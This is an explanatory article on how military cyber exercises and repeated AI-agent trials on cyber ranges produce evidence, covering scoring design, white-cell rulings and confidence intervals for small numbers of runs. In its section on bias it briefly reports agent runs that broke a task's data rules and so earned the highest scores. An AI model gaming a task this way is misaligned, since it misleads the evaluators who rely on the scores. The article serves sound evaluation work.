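# One-off military cyber exercises and repeated trials of AI agents

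## What an exercise can show and what repeated runs can show

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people can practise or test attacks and defences without touching a live system. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ranges that also imitate the internet around an organisation's network, including web pages and email. The guide lists two uses for ranges, which are hands-on training in a safe and legal setting and security testing of products and networks.

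Armed forces and governments have long trained people on cyber ranges. More recently, government institutes have used them to test whether AI models can move through a network without human help. Exercises and AI tests need much the same infrastructure but produce different evidence. An exercise produces one detailed record of how a particular group of people performed on particular days, whereas testers can have an AI model repeat the same attempt ten or a hundred times and count the successes.

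### Who takes part in an exercise

An exercise is a scheduled event in which human teams play a scenario on a range, normally once. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, and a green team builds the range and keeps it running. The white cell, also called the white team, controls the event. Its staff answer questions, introduce events and tasks during play (injects), and rule on what happened and how many points it earns (adjudication). NÚKIB, the Czech national cyber agency, staffs its white team with managers and planners who are more skilled in running projects than in technology.

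In NÚKIB's exercises the green team works closely with the red team, because someone has to distinguish a system under attack from one that is simply not working. The distinction affects the score, which depends partly on the availability of legitimate services. Vykopal (2017) reported the same problem at Masaryk University in *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range*. When a blue team reports something odd, the white team needs to know whether it is part of the exercise or a failure of the range itself.

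Organisers hold exercises to train people, to test procedures and to get units or countries used to working together. Those aims justify interference. If a blue team locks itself out of its own servers in the first hour, the white cell may well restore them, because a team with nothing to defend learns little for the rest of the day. This is sensible for training, but it changes the experiment halfway through for anyone using the exercise as a measurement.

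### What a run consists of

A run is one complete attempt by an AI agent at a scenario, from a clean starting state to a stopping rule. The agent consists of an AI model that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, describe the harness as the program that controls the model's input, its available tools and whether work continues after each step. Changing the harness therefore creates a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

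A clean start means every machine on the range is back in its original state and the agent has no notes from earlier attempts. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one run (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The stopping rule ends the run, usually when the agent reaches the final goal or uses up the budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such test, which used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An agent with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, tried to steal data from a protected internal database. The test used five independent runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and the harness condensed earlier text so that long attempts could continue. Testers can score such runs by success rate, the share that reach the final goal,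 or by milestone score, the number of predefined steps each run completed.

The purpose of fixing these conditions is to estimate a quantity and compare models on it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the ranges of the British government's AI Security Institute, Ghanem (2025) said the results can provide evidence for regulation and large policy decisions, and give defenders specific advice about how AI attackers behave. Ghanem considered ranges built to train people often poorly suited to these uses, because they narrow the player's options to demonstrate a single vulnerability. An attacker on a real corporate network has to explore paths that may lead nowhere and avoid detection while doing so.

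Besides counting runs, Ghanem's colleagues worked with a model on a hard task, giving it hints to see what it needed to solve it. This produces an expert's judgement of how close the model is to solving the task, and in that respect it is more like an exercise than a trial.

### Why an agent can start afresh and a team cannot

After one exercise, the blue team knows where the attack came in and the red team knows which defences held. If the same people play the same scenario again, the results reflect memory as well as skill. Using new people avoids this, but differences between teams are then hard to separate from what the organisers wanted to measure, and recruiting ten comparable teams is rarely practical. Even Locked Shields, the large yearly exercise of the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, gives each team one attempt at that year's scenario.

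Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the harness stores nothing and the operators reset the range, the tenth run starts from the same conditions as the first.

Both conditions can fail. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on a target. A test that scored the later model on that target would partly measure the earlier model's work. A company that hosts a model can also change the build behind the model's name at any time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed agent versions and model names but still had to count any such change as part of their run-to-run variation. An agent is also not fresh if it met the answer in training. Ghanem pointed out that players of public hacking puzzles post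 their solutions online. A model that has learned one of these solutions can use it in every run.

### Where the variation comes from

Human results vary with the players' skill, what they learn during play, their fatigue and the make-up of the team. They also vary with the red team's choices, since a different first target can change how the exercise unfolds. Military testers deliberately accept much of this variation. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that real operators on realistic missions against a responsive opponent produce noisy data, and some of that noise is variation that matters in combat. But a single exercise cannot separate the causes. A blue team that loses its mail server at the end of a long shift may have lacked skill, been tired or faced an unusually good attacker.

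Agents do not tire, but their runs also differ. A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. In practice, outputs still differ because of rounding in the arithmetic and because the serving software groups requests in varying batches. Timing and tools also cause variation. For example, a network scan that times out in one run and returns results in another can send the agent down a different path. Results also depend on the scenario, since one network may be easy for an agent and another impossible.

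Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs using 60,000 runs. They gave each of six agents 500 software-repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten rounds, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

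An average over 500 tasks smooths out most of the chance in any one of them. A range test with a single scenario lacks that averaging, so it is more like a single task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software. One model there scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results from repeated runs of a typical pairing varied more than the averages of the six pairings did. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

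### What one success, or three in ten, can establish

A 95% confidence interval, which can be calculated from a handful of runs, is the range of true success rates compatible with those runs at that level. The true success rate is the share of successes in an unlimited series of runs under the same conditions. When each run either succeeds or fails, the standard exact version is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and follows directly from the binomial distribution.

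Suppose an agent succeeds in k of n independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of exactly i successes is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs succeed. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of p at which the chance of k or more successes is 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which the chance of k or fewer successes is 2.5%. These two chances add up to the 5% that the interval leaves out.

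With one success in one run, the chance of at least one success equals the success rate, p, so the lower limit is 0.025. A perfect record is consistent with a success rate of 1, so the upper limit is 1. The interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, which rules out only that the feat is impossible or very rare.

UK AISI reported that the model GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones. If the true success rate were 6.7%, three or more successes in ten runs would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65.2%, three or fewer would occur equally often. The result is therefore consistent with a true success rate as low as about one in fifteen or as high as nearly two in three.

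Many evaluators instead use a shortcut, taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score as the 95% interval. For an observed success rate r over n runs, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). Miller (2024), working at the AI company Anthropic, set out much of the reasoning in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller objected that developers treated evaluations as contests for the highest number and neglected what other sciences know about experiments, and recommended printing a standard error beside every score. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and Miller's examples were tests with 164 to 9,622 questions.

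Cyber ranges rarely supply that many observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed what goes wrong with few. When every run succeeds or every run fails, r(1 − r) is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the matter were certain. In their simulations the shortcut gave intervals that were too narrow at small samples, and even with 100 observations its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves well with little data, and they consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. The formulas give these values:

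| Successes | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Normal shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 20.7% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| 30 of 100 | 21.2% to 40.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% | 21.0% to 39.0% |

For a claim about a dangerous ability, the cautious exact interval seems a better default than the Wilson interval. With only ten runs, the choice between them matters much less than the small sample. Both assume that the runs are independent and share one true rate. Files left on the cyber range by an earlier run, or a change of model build mid-test, would break that assumption.

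The interval also applies only to the scenario the agent played. Miller split the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from chance in the answers. Repeating the same questions reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. A scenario in a range test corresponds to a question, so running one scenario ten times does not reduce the variance from the choice of scenario.

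Official guidance took up this distinction in 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication AI 800-3 in February, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. It recommends that evaluators state which one they are estimating. Estimates for the wider population need a wider uncertainty interval. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* had invited comments on a draft about testing models and agents, which includes practices for analysing and reporting results. Both publications cover benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, so anyone who runs a cyber range would have to adapt the advice.

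### Errors that more runs do not remove

Random error is chance variation around the true rate. More runs reduce it, but slowly, because halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Bias pushes every run in the same direction, so repetition does not reduce it.

Fixed token budgets, for example, can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones, according to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*. Suppose an agent needs 150 million tokens to finish an attack and every run stops at 100 million. A thousand runs would then give a success rate of zero, with an exact interval from 0% to 0.4%. That figure is correct for the agent on that budget, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of what an attacker with more money could do with the same agent, and the narrow interval makes it look trustworthy.

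Other biases come from how the model is set up. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies, warns that poorly suited prompts can hide a model's abilities, and that a provider may serve a degraded model without this showing in the totals. The guidance does not formally cover agent tests, but it describes many of its practices as applicable to them.

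Bias can also inflate an agent's score. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 repeated runs broke the task's rules on data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. An automatic scorer that checked only the result would have ranked those seven runs first. A white cell watching an exercise might notice a trick and disallow it, but it can also introduce bias if its staff are lenient with a struggling team. The International Network advises evaluators to look for such errors in AI tests by reading the transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd results.

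## Locked Shields and US exercises, played once and judged by people

Locked Shields is a live-fire exercise, meaning the red team attacks in real time. Its organiser, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), held the first one in 2010. The latest, in April 2026, involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, with 16 blue teams facing about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

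Locked Shields began much smaller. CCDCOE (2012) announced nine blue teams for that year, most of them each representing a single country. A year later, ten teams of ten people, each team with one or two legal advisers, faced one red team. Kasak (2024) counted 250 people in the whole event. According to Kasak's slides, the exercise is meant to test whether defenders are ready for attacks at full speed, with more events and more stress than daily work involves.

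### From rehearsal to debrief

The exercise's scenario is a conflict between two fictional island states in the North Atlantic, Berylia and Crimsonia. The blue teams play rapid-reaction teams that help Berylia, and the red team attacks on behalf of Crimsonia.

About a month before the main event, CCDCOE holds a Partners' Run, which University of Tartu (2026) describes as the official preliminary run. In March 2026 it had 16 teams from universities, companies and defence organisations. Dynatrace (2026), a software company whose staff took part, reported about 6,000 attacks. USTP's *Warm up for NATO CCDCOE cyber defence exercise* (2026) lists a joint AI research team among the players. The run lets the organisers rehearse against real defenders, but the national teams play only in April.

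Those teams connect from their own countries. One team, from NATO, Norway and Iceland, played at the Norwegian Cyber Command in Lillehammer on 21 to 23 April, according to NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026). Those dates fit the three-day timetable in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), a case study by people who help to run Locked Shields. Blue teams get one day to learn their network, then face two days of attacks, and each attack day has two phases.

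The organisers build the networks in advance and give every blue team the same layout. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the 2018 version. Each team had 140 machines offering 1,425 services, such as websites and mail, and had to keep them all running. The machines ranged from ordinary Windows and Linux computers to Siemens industrial controllers, flight controllers and gateways for 4G phone networks. The 2026 teams also defended power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system. AWS (2026), the cloud supplier, reported that more than half of that year's virtual machines ran in its cloud.

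The red team uses three classes of attack. Web attacks exploit weaknesses in websites, such as a form that passes unchecked input to the server. Network attacks exploit flaws such as poor firewall rules. Client-side attacks need a user to make a mistake, so the red team asks the user simulation team, the part of the white cell that plays the office workers, to open a file or upload a picture. The trick is assumed to have worked. The attackers usually target the secrecy and integrity of data first and leave attempts to knock out services until the final stages.

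The blue teams also submit two reports once per phase, a situation report for senior decision-makers and a report on the threat. Their lawyers analyse legal problems from the attacks, their media staff handle simulated social media and sometimes a live interview, and their forensic specialists search data files for traces of an intruder.

Straight after play, the organisers hold a "hot wash", a session where the teams give their first impressions. In *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, Maennel (2017) described a review workshop about a month later and individual reports giving each team a chronological record of the attacks from the red team's perspective. Maennel also wrote that the number of teams makes a personal touch difficult.

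### How a team gains and loses points

Each blue team starts with a budget of points. Availability is the largest automated part of the score. In 2018 the scoring server connected to each service at least once a minute and recorded whether it responded correctly, making 34 million checks in 16 hours of play. The system uses these results to calculate each service's uptime, U, on a scale from 0 to 1. A service's weight, W, is the most points it can earn. Pihelgas multiplies W by a coefficient, W^(U − 1), so a service earns W^U points. The table applies this formula to one service with a high weight and one with a low weight.

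| Uptime | Time down in 16 hours | Points, W = 1,000 | Points, W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99% | about 10 minutes | 933 | 95 |
| 90% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 501 | 63 |
| 80% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 251 | 40 |
| 50% | 8 hours | 32 | 10 |

Pihelgas justified this harsh curve by industry standards, since customers commonly expect uptime of 99.9% or more. But under this curve, two teams with the same total downtime can lose different numbers of points. Suppose each team has 3 hours and 12 minutes of downtime on services worth 1,000 points each. A team whose downtime all falls on one service loses 749 points, while a team whose downtime is split equally between two services loses 998.

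In 2021 the organisers replaced the exponential curve with an S-shaped one. The idea is that users barely mind a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and then stop caring whether a useless service works 5% or 10% of the time. This seems plausible, but *Trends and challenges* acknowledges that nobody has yet established whether real users feel that way.

Blue teams have also tried to fool the checks. Some set up dummy services that answered any request, and others replaced a working website with static copies of its pages. Pihelgas responded with scripts that behave like customers, logging in to an online shop and putting items in the basket. A team that recognised the scoring server could also let it through the firewall and block everyone else. To prevent this, the server changed its addresses every five to ten minutes, varied the interval between checks and identified itself as an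 ordinary web browser.

As a second check, people on the user simulation team regularly try a list of things an employee should be able to do. When something fails, they open a ticket, and the blue team loses more points the longer it takes to fix the problem.

Teams also lose points when attacks succeed. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) notes that red-team members report what they achieved, and that scorers use event logs to determine whether automated exploits worked. In 2018, a team could lose roughly as many points to attacks as it could earn for availability, which was about a third of all positive points.

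Software marks most of the forensic answers, but people grade the reports, the legal analyses and the media work. They score each aspect of a task from 0 to 12. The maximum of 12 is a compromise between groups of graders who wanted different numbers of levels. Those who prefer three can give 0, 6 or 12, and those who prefer four can give 0, 4, 8 or 12. Software then weights each grade by the task's importance.

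This last step is fairly new. In earlier years graders awarded points directly, and a total could mislead anyone who did not know the maximum. For example, a score of 1,600 looks better than 350, but it reflects much weaker work if the maximums are 3,200 and 360. Keeping the grade separate from the importance lets the organisers look at quality on its own afterwards.

### How organisers choose the weights

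The organisers set the scoring weights each year. Technical categories usually carry 65 to 75 percent of the score, and the reporting, legal and media tasks carry the rest. The organisers give uptime and attacks equal totals so that a team cannot come out ahead by taking its systems offline to protect them. Since the red team leaves attacks on availability until late, most lost uptime results from blue teams' own overcautious defences.

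Many other design choices in such exercises rest on intuition or experience, according to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*. These choices matter more when teams are close. Suppose one team earns 80% of the technical points and 50% of the others, while a rival earns 70% and 75%. The first team wins by 72.5 to 71.25 if the technical part counts for 75% of the total, but loses by 71.75 to 69.5 if it counts for 65%. Both weightings are within the range that Locked Shields normally uses.

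Similar total scores can also hide large differences between teams. The 2022 study compares three real teams with nearly the same final score. Two kept their services running well but let in more attacks. The third was much better at stopping the red team but lost uptime, probably because of its own defensive measures. An employer choosing a team to guard a hospital would find these differences more useful than the total score.

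Balancing a scenario is harder when its parts depend on each other. The study gives the example of two teams that are equally good at crisis communication, one of which is much better at protecting its network. In a realistic scenario, the better defenders may avoid the crisis and so have less chance to show how they would handle it. Giving every team the same crisis would make the communication scores comparable, but what a team did would no longer affect what happened to it.

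Deadlines raise a similar difficulty. If late reports earn nothing, a late report from a team that understood the situation scores the same as one from a team that did not. A team leader busy restoring services might reasonably send a report ten minutes late. A very early report, however, may contain information too old to act on. The study suggests scoring curves with some tolerance around the deadline, which reduces the problem but requires someone to choose another set of numbers.

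About one in ten blue-team members (238 people) answered the 2022 feedback survey, and 13% of them, about 30 people, raised scoring without being specifically asked about it. They most often wanted clearer and more transparent scoring, followed by reasons for their scores and feedback. Because the respondents were a small, self-selected group, the survey is useful for identifying complaints but not for measuring how common they are.

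Maennel reported that the organisers had earlier kept the scoring rules from the blue teams so that nobody would chase points, and that they moved towards full disclosure after the 2016 exercise. Secrecy makes scores harder to interpret, because a team that does not know how many points a mail server is worth has to guess where to put its people, and part of its score reflects how well it guessed. According to the 2022 study, there is still a case for concealing some details, because this gives organisers room to deal with surprises.

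The rules also change between editions. SecurityWeek (2025) reported a redesigned scoring system for the 2025 exercise that rewarded collaboration and resilience. A country that scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 may therefore have improved, or it may already have had the strengths that the new system rewarded more.

### The white cell's working day

The most detailed public account of what a white cell does comes from the Cyber Defense Exercise, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) began in 2001 as a yearly competition for military academies. NSA's *CDX 2017 Exercise Directive* (2017) describes it as lasting a week. The staff of the 2016 edition worked under the *White Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016).

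Each blue team had two kinds of white-cell representative. One sat with the team at its academy and the other worked at the exercise headquarters in Maryland. They stayed in constant contact through a logged chat system so that other white-cell staff could follow decisions as they happened.

At the start of the working day, the white cell posted a notice on an announcement board that all teams could read. During the day it issued orders to install particular security updates, mostly on a fixed timetable, with extra orders when the infrastructure needed them. It also released injects with little or no warning. In this exercise, injects simulated additions or changes to a team's network. A local representative might mention a new post, but each team was responsible for checking the board.

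Most of the remaining work came in through tickets. Anyone in the exercise could open one to ask a question, report an incident or complain about another side's tactics. The ticket normally went to the local representative, who gathered the facts and handled it until it was answered. The head of the white cell and the technical lead both had to approve any decision that might change a score. A blue team that disliked its local representative's answer could ask headquarters to review it.

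The rules strictly limited help. A representative could work with the engineers to find out whether a fault lay with headquarters or with the academy. If it lay with the academy, the students had to fix it alone, and white-cell members could not give them the solution. If the exercise leaders chose to release additional information, they had to send it promptly to all blue teams. A team that locked itself out of its own server would therefore have had to find its own way back in. These limits were hard on the students but made the comparison between academies cleaner.

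The tickets also let staff check whether they had treated similar cases alike, because each one recorded the decision and any documents or earlier tickets behind it. The white cell handled tickets only in working hours, with a telephone for emergencies. The red cell in the following year's exercise attacked 24 hours a day, according to NSA's *CDX 2017* (2017). If the red cell kept the same hours in 2016, a dispute over a night attack had to wait until morning while play went on.

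### Certifying US teams at Cyber Flag

US Cyber Command has used an exercise to decide whether its own teams are ready for operations. C4ISRNET's *Cyber Flag exclusive what goes into validating a cyber team* (2017) describes the 2017 Cyber Flag exercise, where 12 teams were working towards full operational capability, the status of a unit that is ready for its whole mission. In Cyber Guard, a separate exercise, participants rehearse defending the whole nation in a simulated disaster, according to C4ISRNET's *An exclusive peek inside Cyber Command's premiere annual exercise* (2017).

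At least five assessors graded each team. A controller in the white cell knew the team's objectives and set the pace, and at least three observers sat with the participants and recorded their actions in a database. An analyst then worked with the opposing force (the red team) to build a visual replay of how the graded team had reacted. The assessors compared the team's actions with set criteria and certified that it had dealt with particular events.

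The staff steered play towards those events. The range builders planted vulnerabilities for the attackers and left out all security updates after December 2016. If a team had not yet shown a skill that the assessors needed to see, the assessors could use an inject to create a situation that required it. Teams reviewed each day's play with the opposing force that evening. The six days of play covered what might normally take a month.

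A team could also ask to repeat a scenario. In an example from C4ISRNET, a team fails to notice data leaving its network, and the staff might rerun the attack, possibly in an easier form or with extra intelligence. This is an exception to the rule that human teams get one attempt. It makes good sense as training, but it changes what a pass means. If a team has a 40% chance of spotting the theft each time, its chance of spotting it at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, even if it learns nothing in between. Hints and an easier version raise that chance further. A commander would learn much more from a certificate that recorded the number of attempts and the help given than from one that recorded only the pass.

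### Sixteen scores and no second attempt

In Locked Shields, all blue teams defend the same kind of network on the same days, against a red team with the same list of objectives. This gives a snapshot of many teams under roughly equal conditions, which helps in comparing them. Few organisations could otherwise arrange this for groups of this size.

Each edition is played only once. A team's score can be treated as the sum of its skill, the quality of the attacks it faced, the rulings it received and chance. If these vary independently, the variance of scores across teams is the sum of their variances, and one edition gives only the total. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Differences in skill alone could produce that, but so could a standard deviation of 6 points from skill combined with 8 points from everything else, because 36 + 64 = 100. The final table would look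 the same in both cases, although skill would account for all of the variance in the first and only 36% in the second.

Adding participants does not solve this, because only teams are scored. Sixteen blue teams played in 2026, down from 22 in 2018, although the event is now very large. The 34 million availability checks are also not independent evidence of skill, because one bad firewall rule can make a service fail every check for an hour, producing 60 or more failures from a single mistake.

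Repeating the exercise with the same teams would help separate lasting skill from luck, but it is hard to arrange. The 2022 study ruled out testing teams before and after the exercise, partly because repeating such a complex set of tasks was not feasible. Comparing results from different years does not work well either, because the teams change. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) names a joint team of Germany and Singapore among the top three. In 2026 Singapore won with Latvia, while Germany came second with Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Singapore's results may reflect the skill of its own defenders or its choice of partners.

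The Partners' Run offers a slightly better clue, because the joint team of the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won it in 2026 for the second year in a row. If all 16 teams had been equally likely to win, the previous winner would have had a 1 in 16 chance of winning again. The repeat win hints at a real difference in skill, but it is only one case, and the team's members may have changed between the two years.

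The teams' scores are also not fully independent, because some parts of the blue teams' networks join up into shared critical infrastructure. A team may need its neighbour to open a connection before power can flow, so a strong team could lose points because of a weak neighbour. The organisers want this dependence because cooperation between countries is one of the things they are trying to train.

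Differences in the attacks are probably a bigger concern. CCDCOE said in 2012 that the red team should attack all blue teams equally, and Maennel found the same aim in 2017. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* calls equal treatment impossible because some attackers are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks. Workshops before the exercise help bring the red team's members to a similar level and synchronise their attacks. Automation makes the attacks even more alike but loses some of the flexibility of a live opponent.

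The US national student competition in cyber defence instead assigned two attackers to each blue team. Cobalt Strike's *National CCDC Red Team Fair and Balanced*, by a member of that red team, says the writer's girlfriend immediately asked what happens when a team gets the less skilled pair. The writer defended the model and considered the 2013 event the fairest of these competitions to date. Assigning pairs guarantees every team some attention from attackers, which a free-for-all does not. The objection still matters for measurement, because when a team faces only one pair, organisers cannot tell whether it did well because it was strong or because the attackers were weak. If the pairs rotated, each would face several teams, and organisers could estimate how hard each pair was to stop.

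### What human judges catch

Rulings also cause differences between teams. Having fewer of them would help, but the organisers of Locked Shields have good reasons not to cut too many. A press release during a national crisis can be accurate and still make the panic worse, and a legal analysis can reach a sensible conclusion through a bad argument. According to the 2022 study, automatic marking was not realistic for such work at the time. AI models could now draft a grade, but someone would still have to decide what a good answer is.

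People also notice problems that the designers of a check did not anticipate. A blue team might restrict the simulated users' access so much that its services stay up and score well but are of little use to anyone. An automatic check may pass these services, but a simulated user is more likely to notice the problem, and the white cell can then penalize the team. The white cell can also award a bonus to a team that lost points because the exercise's own infrastructure failed. Both kinds of ruling correct the score, provided the staff examine every team equally closely.

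At Cyber Flag, human observers served mainly to explain failures. A team with adequate technical skills might miss a theft of data because the person in charge of intelligence was not paying attention. An observer in the room can see that, whereas network records would show only that nobody responded. The explanation is more useful than a precise score to a commander deciding what the team should practise next.

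*Lessons Learned from NATO's Cyber Defence exercise Locked Shields 2015* recounts how the German-Dutch team protected its own industrial control system and then those of all the other teams. This presented the judges with a move that no scoring rule was likely to cover. The organisers rewarded the team, which finished tenth overall, but undid the protection on the other teams' systems so that they could still practise. This also helped the comparison between teams, because an automatic scorer might otherwise have credited the others for defences they had not built. The reward is harder to defend as measurement, because the other teams had no reason to think such a move would count.

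## Using exercises and defence ranges as experiments

All the blue teams in an exercise defend the same kind of network under the same rules, which makes exercises appealing as experiments. A researcher might use one to test whether a protective measure works, or whether a vulnerability rating predicts which systems attackers break into.

*Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) distinguishes internal from external validity. Internal validity is confidence in a conclusion within the experiment, for example that a server stayed safe because of a firewall rule and not because the attacker was clumsy. External validity is the extent to which the conclusion holds in the real world. Internal validity depends heavily on controllability, the extent to which the experimenter can set the factors that affect the result.

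Exercises do fairly well on external validity, because real people defend realistic systems under pressure. They do worse on controllability, because organisers design the network but each blue team brings its own people, tools and plans. Killourhy and Maxion recommend comparative experiments, which test alternatives side by side, and consider them rare in computer-security research. To run one at Locked Shields, CCDCOE would have to pick half the blue teams at random and tell them to use, say, a particular web filter, and countries that have prepared for months to win are unlikely to agree.

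Researchers can still use the conditions that an exercise holds fixed. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, questioned fifteen experts about attacks that run the attacker's code on someone else's machine. The questions covered three factors: the attacker's access, a memory protection, and the severity of the vulnerabilities with available exploits. The exercise network fixed everything else, so all the experts had the same situation in mind. They thought access mattered most, but this is a measure of opinion, and they could share a mistaken belief.

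Holm and Sommestad (2017) tried real attacks on 204 vulnerable machines in a cyber range instead of relying on opinions. An automated scanner's results determined which exploits they used, and they made 1,223 attempts under a fixed procedure. Eight attempts (0.7%) succeeded. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 1.3%, but it assumes that the attempts were independent, and all eight successes used the same exploit. They concluded that such attacks were too complicated for novices who could not tune them. The data support that conclusion well, but they include only one exploit that worked.

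### Six teams in Baltic Cyber Shield

Baltic Cyber Shield, held in May 2010, was a forerunner of Locked Shields. According to Geers (2011), in *Live Fire Exercise*, six blue teams defended simulated power companies against a red team of 20 for two days. Research was one of the exercise's purposes from the start. Andersson, Granåsen and colleagues (2011), in *Exploratory Sequential Data Analysis of a Cyber Defence Exercise*, reconstructed the attacks and countermeasures and counted the attacks each side reported on different types of service. Comparing the two sides' reports is useful because an attack that only the attackers reported may be one the defenders missed.

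Granåsen and Andersson then used the exercise to study what makes a team effective. Tammsoo says they used six methods, including automatic availability checks, analysis of intrusion-detection logs and a reconstruction of system events. Observers' reports and surveys covered how the teams were organised and worked. Teams whose communication broke down failed to report incidents in time and scored lower on analysis and reporting. Granåsen and Andersson concluded that no single measure was enough and that judging a team requires both technical and behavioural data.

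The conclusion is sensible, but six teams is a very small sample for explaining why some did better than others. At that size, a correlation between a team trait and the score has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If researchers test 20 traits unrelated to the score, about one should pass by chance. A study like this is more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Such studies are also slow to produce. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) notes that a similar study of the 2015 Cyber Shield exercise relied on manual analysis, which took too much work to give participants feedback based on the data.

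### Four teams at Locked Shields 2024

In a master's thesis finished in January 2026, Tammsoo studied which blue-team tactics worked at Locked Shields 2024. Tammsoo hoped to interview all 18 teams but got usable material from four, in seven interviews about nine months after the exercise. The questions covered team structure, planned tactics, automation, improvisation and lessons learned. Tammsoo sorted the answers into categories and compared them with the official scores. In 2025, CCDCOE tried to study similar questions using only a survey, but it also got a very low response rate, and the answers had too little detail to explain the teams' choices.

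Of the four teams, F and H mainly wanted to teach newcomers, while J and P wanted to win. P won, and J finished in the top three.

| Team | Main aim | Members | Availability | Web-attack penalty | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Teaching | 118 | 16,368 | −2,150 | 9,511 | 54,003 |
| H | Teaching | 240 | 14,908 | −3,367 | 14,505 | 55,069 |
| J | Winning | 285 | 15,634 | −679 | 12,158 | 62,527 |
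| P | Winning | 205 | 16,463 | −962 | 14,478 | 63,053 |
| Average of 18 | | | 15,420 | −2,576 | 12,226 | 54,246 |

Team F isolated each web application so that an intruder could not get any further, instead of trying to repair every flaw. The team reasoned that fixing 19 of 20 flaws achieves nothing if the red team knows all 20. Attackers defaced pages and leaked data, but they could not bring the web servers down, and F's availability score was above average. Tammsoo's thesis treats this as support for the tactic. It may well be, but Team P scored slightly higher on availability with a different approach, and nobody knows how F would have scored without the isolation.

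J's experience shows that a category score reveals little about any one tactic. Because of a communication breakdown, J never ran a script intended to stop attacks that depend on users' mistakes, and early attacks of that kind succeeded. Yet J's penalty in the relevant category was 1,887 points, the smallest of the four and about half the 18-team average. J presumably lost points by not running the script, but its other defences more than made up for them.

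Tammsoo recommends rehearsals, clear routes for passing problems upwards and manual backups for automation. J and P both rehearsed thoroughly. J held weekly meetings and several full-team rehearsals, and P ran two large internal exercises. But these teams also wanted to win, and their interviewees rated their teams' expertise highly. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of rehearsal, motivation and expertise. Even if rehearsal had no effect, two teams picked at random from the four would be the top two one time in six.

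P's total score was 9,050 points higher than F's, but 4,967 points of that lead came from legal work, which has little to do with either team's technical tactics. Availability contributed only 95 points.

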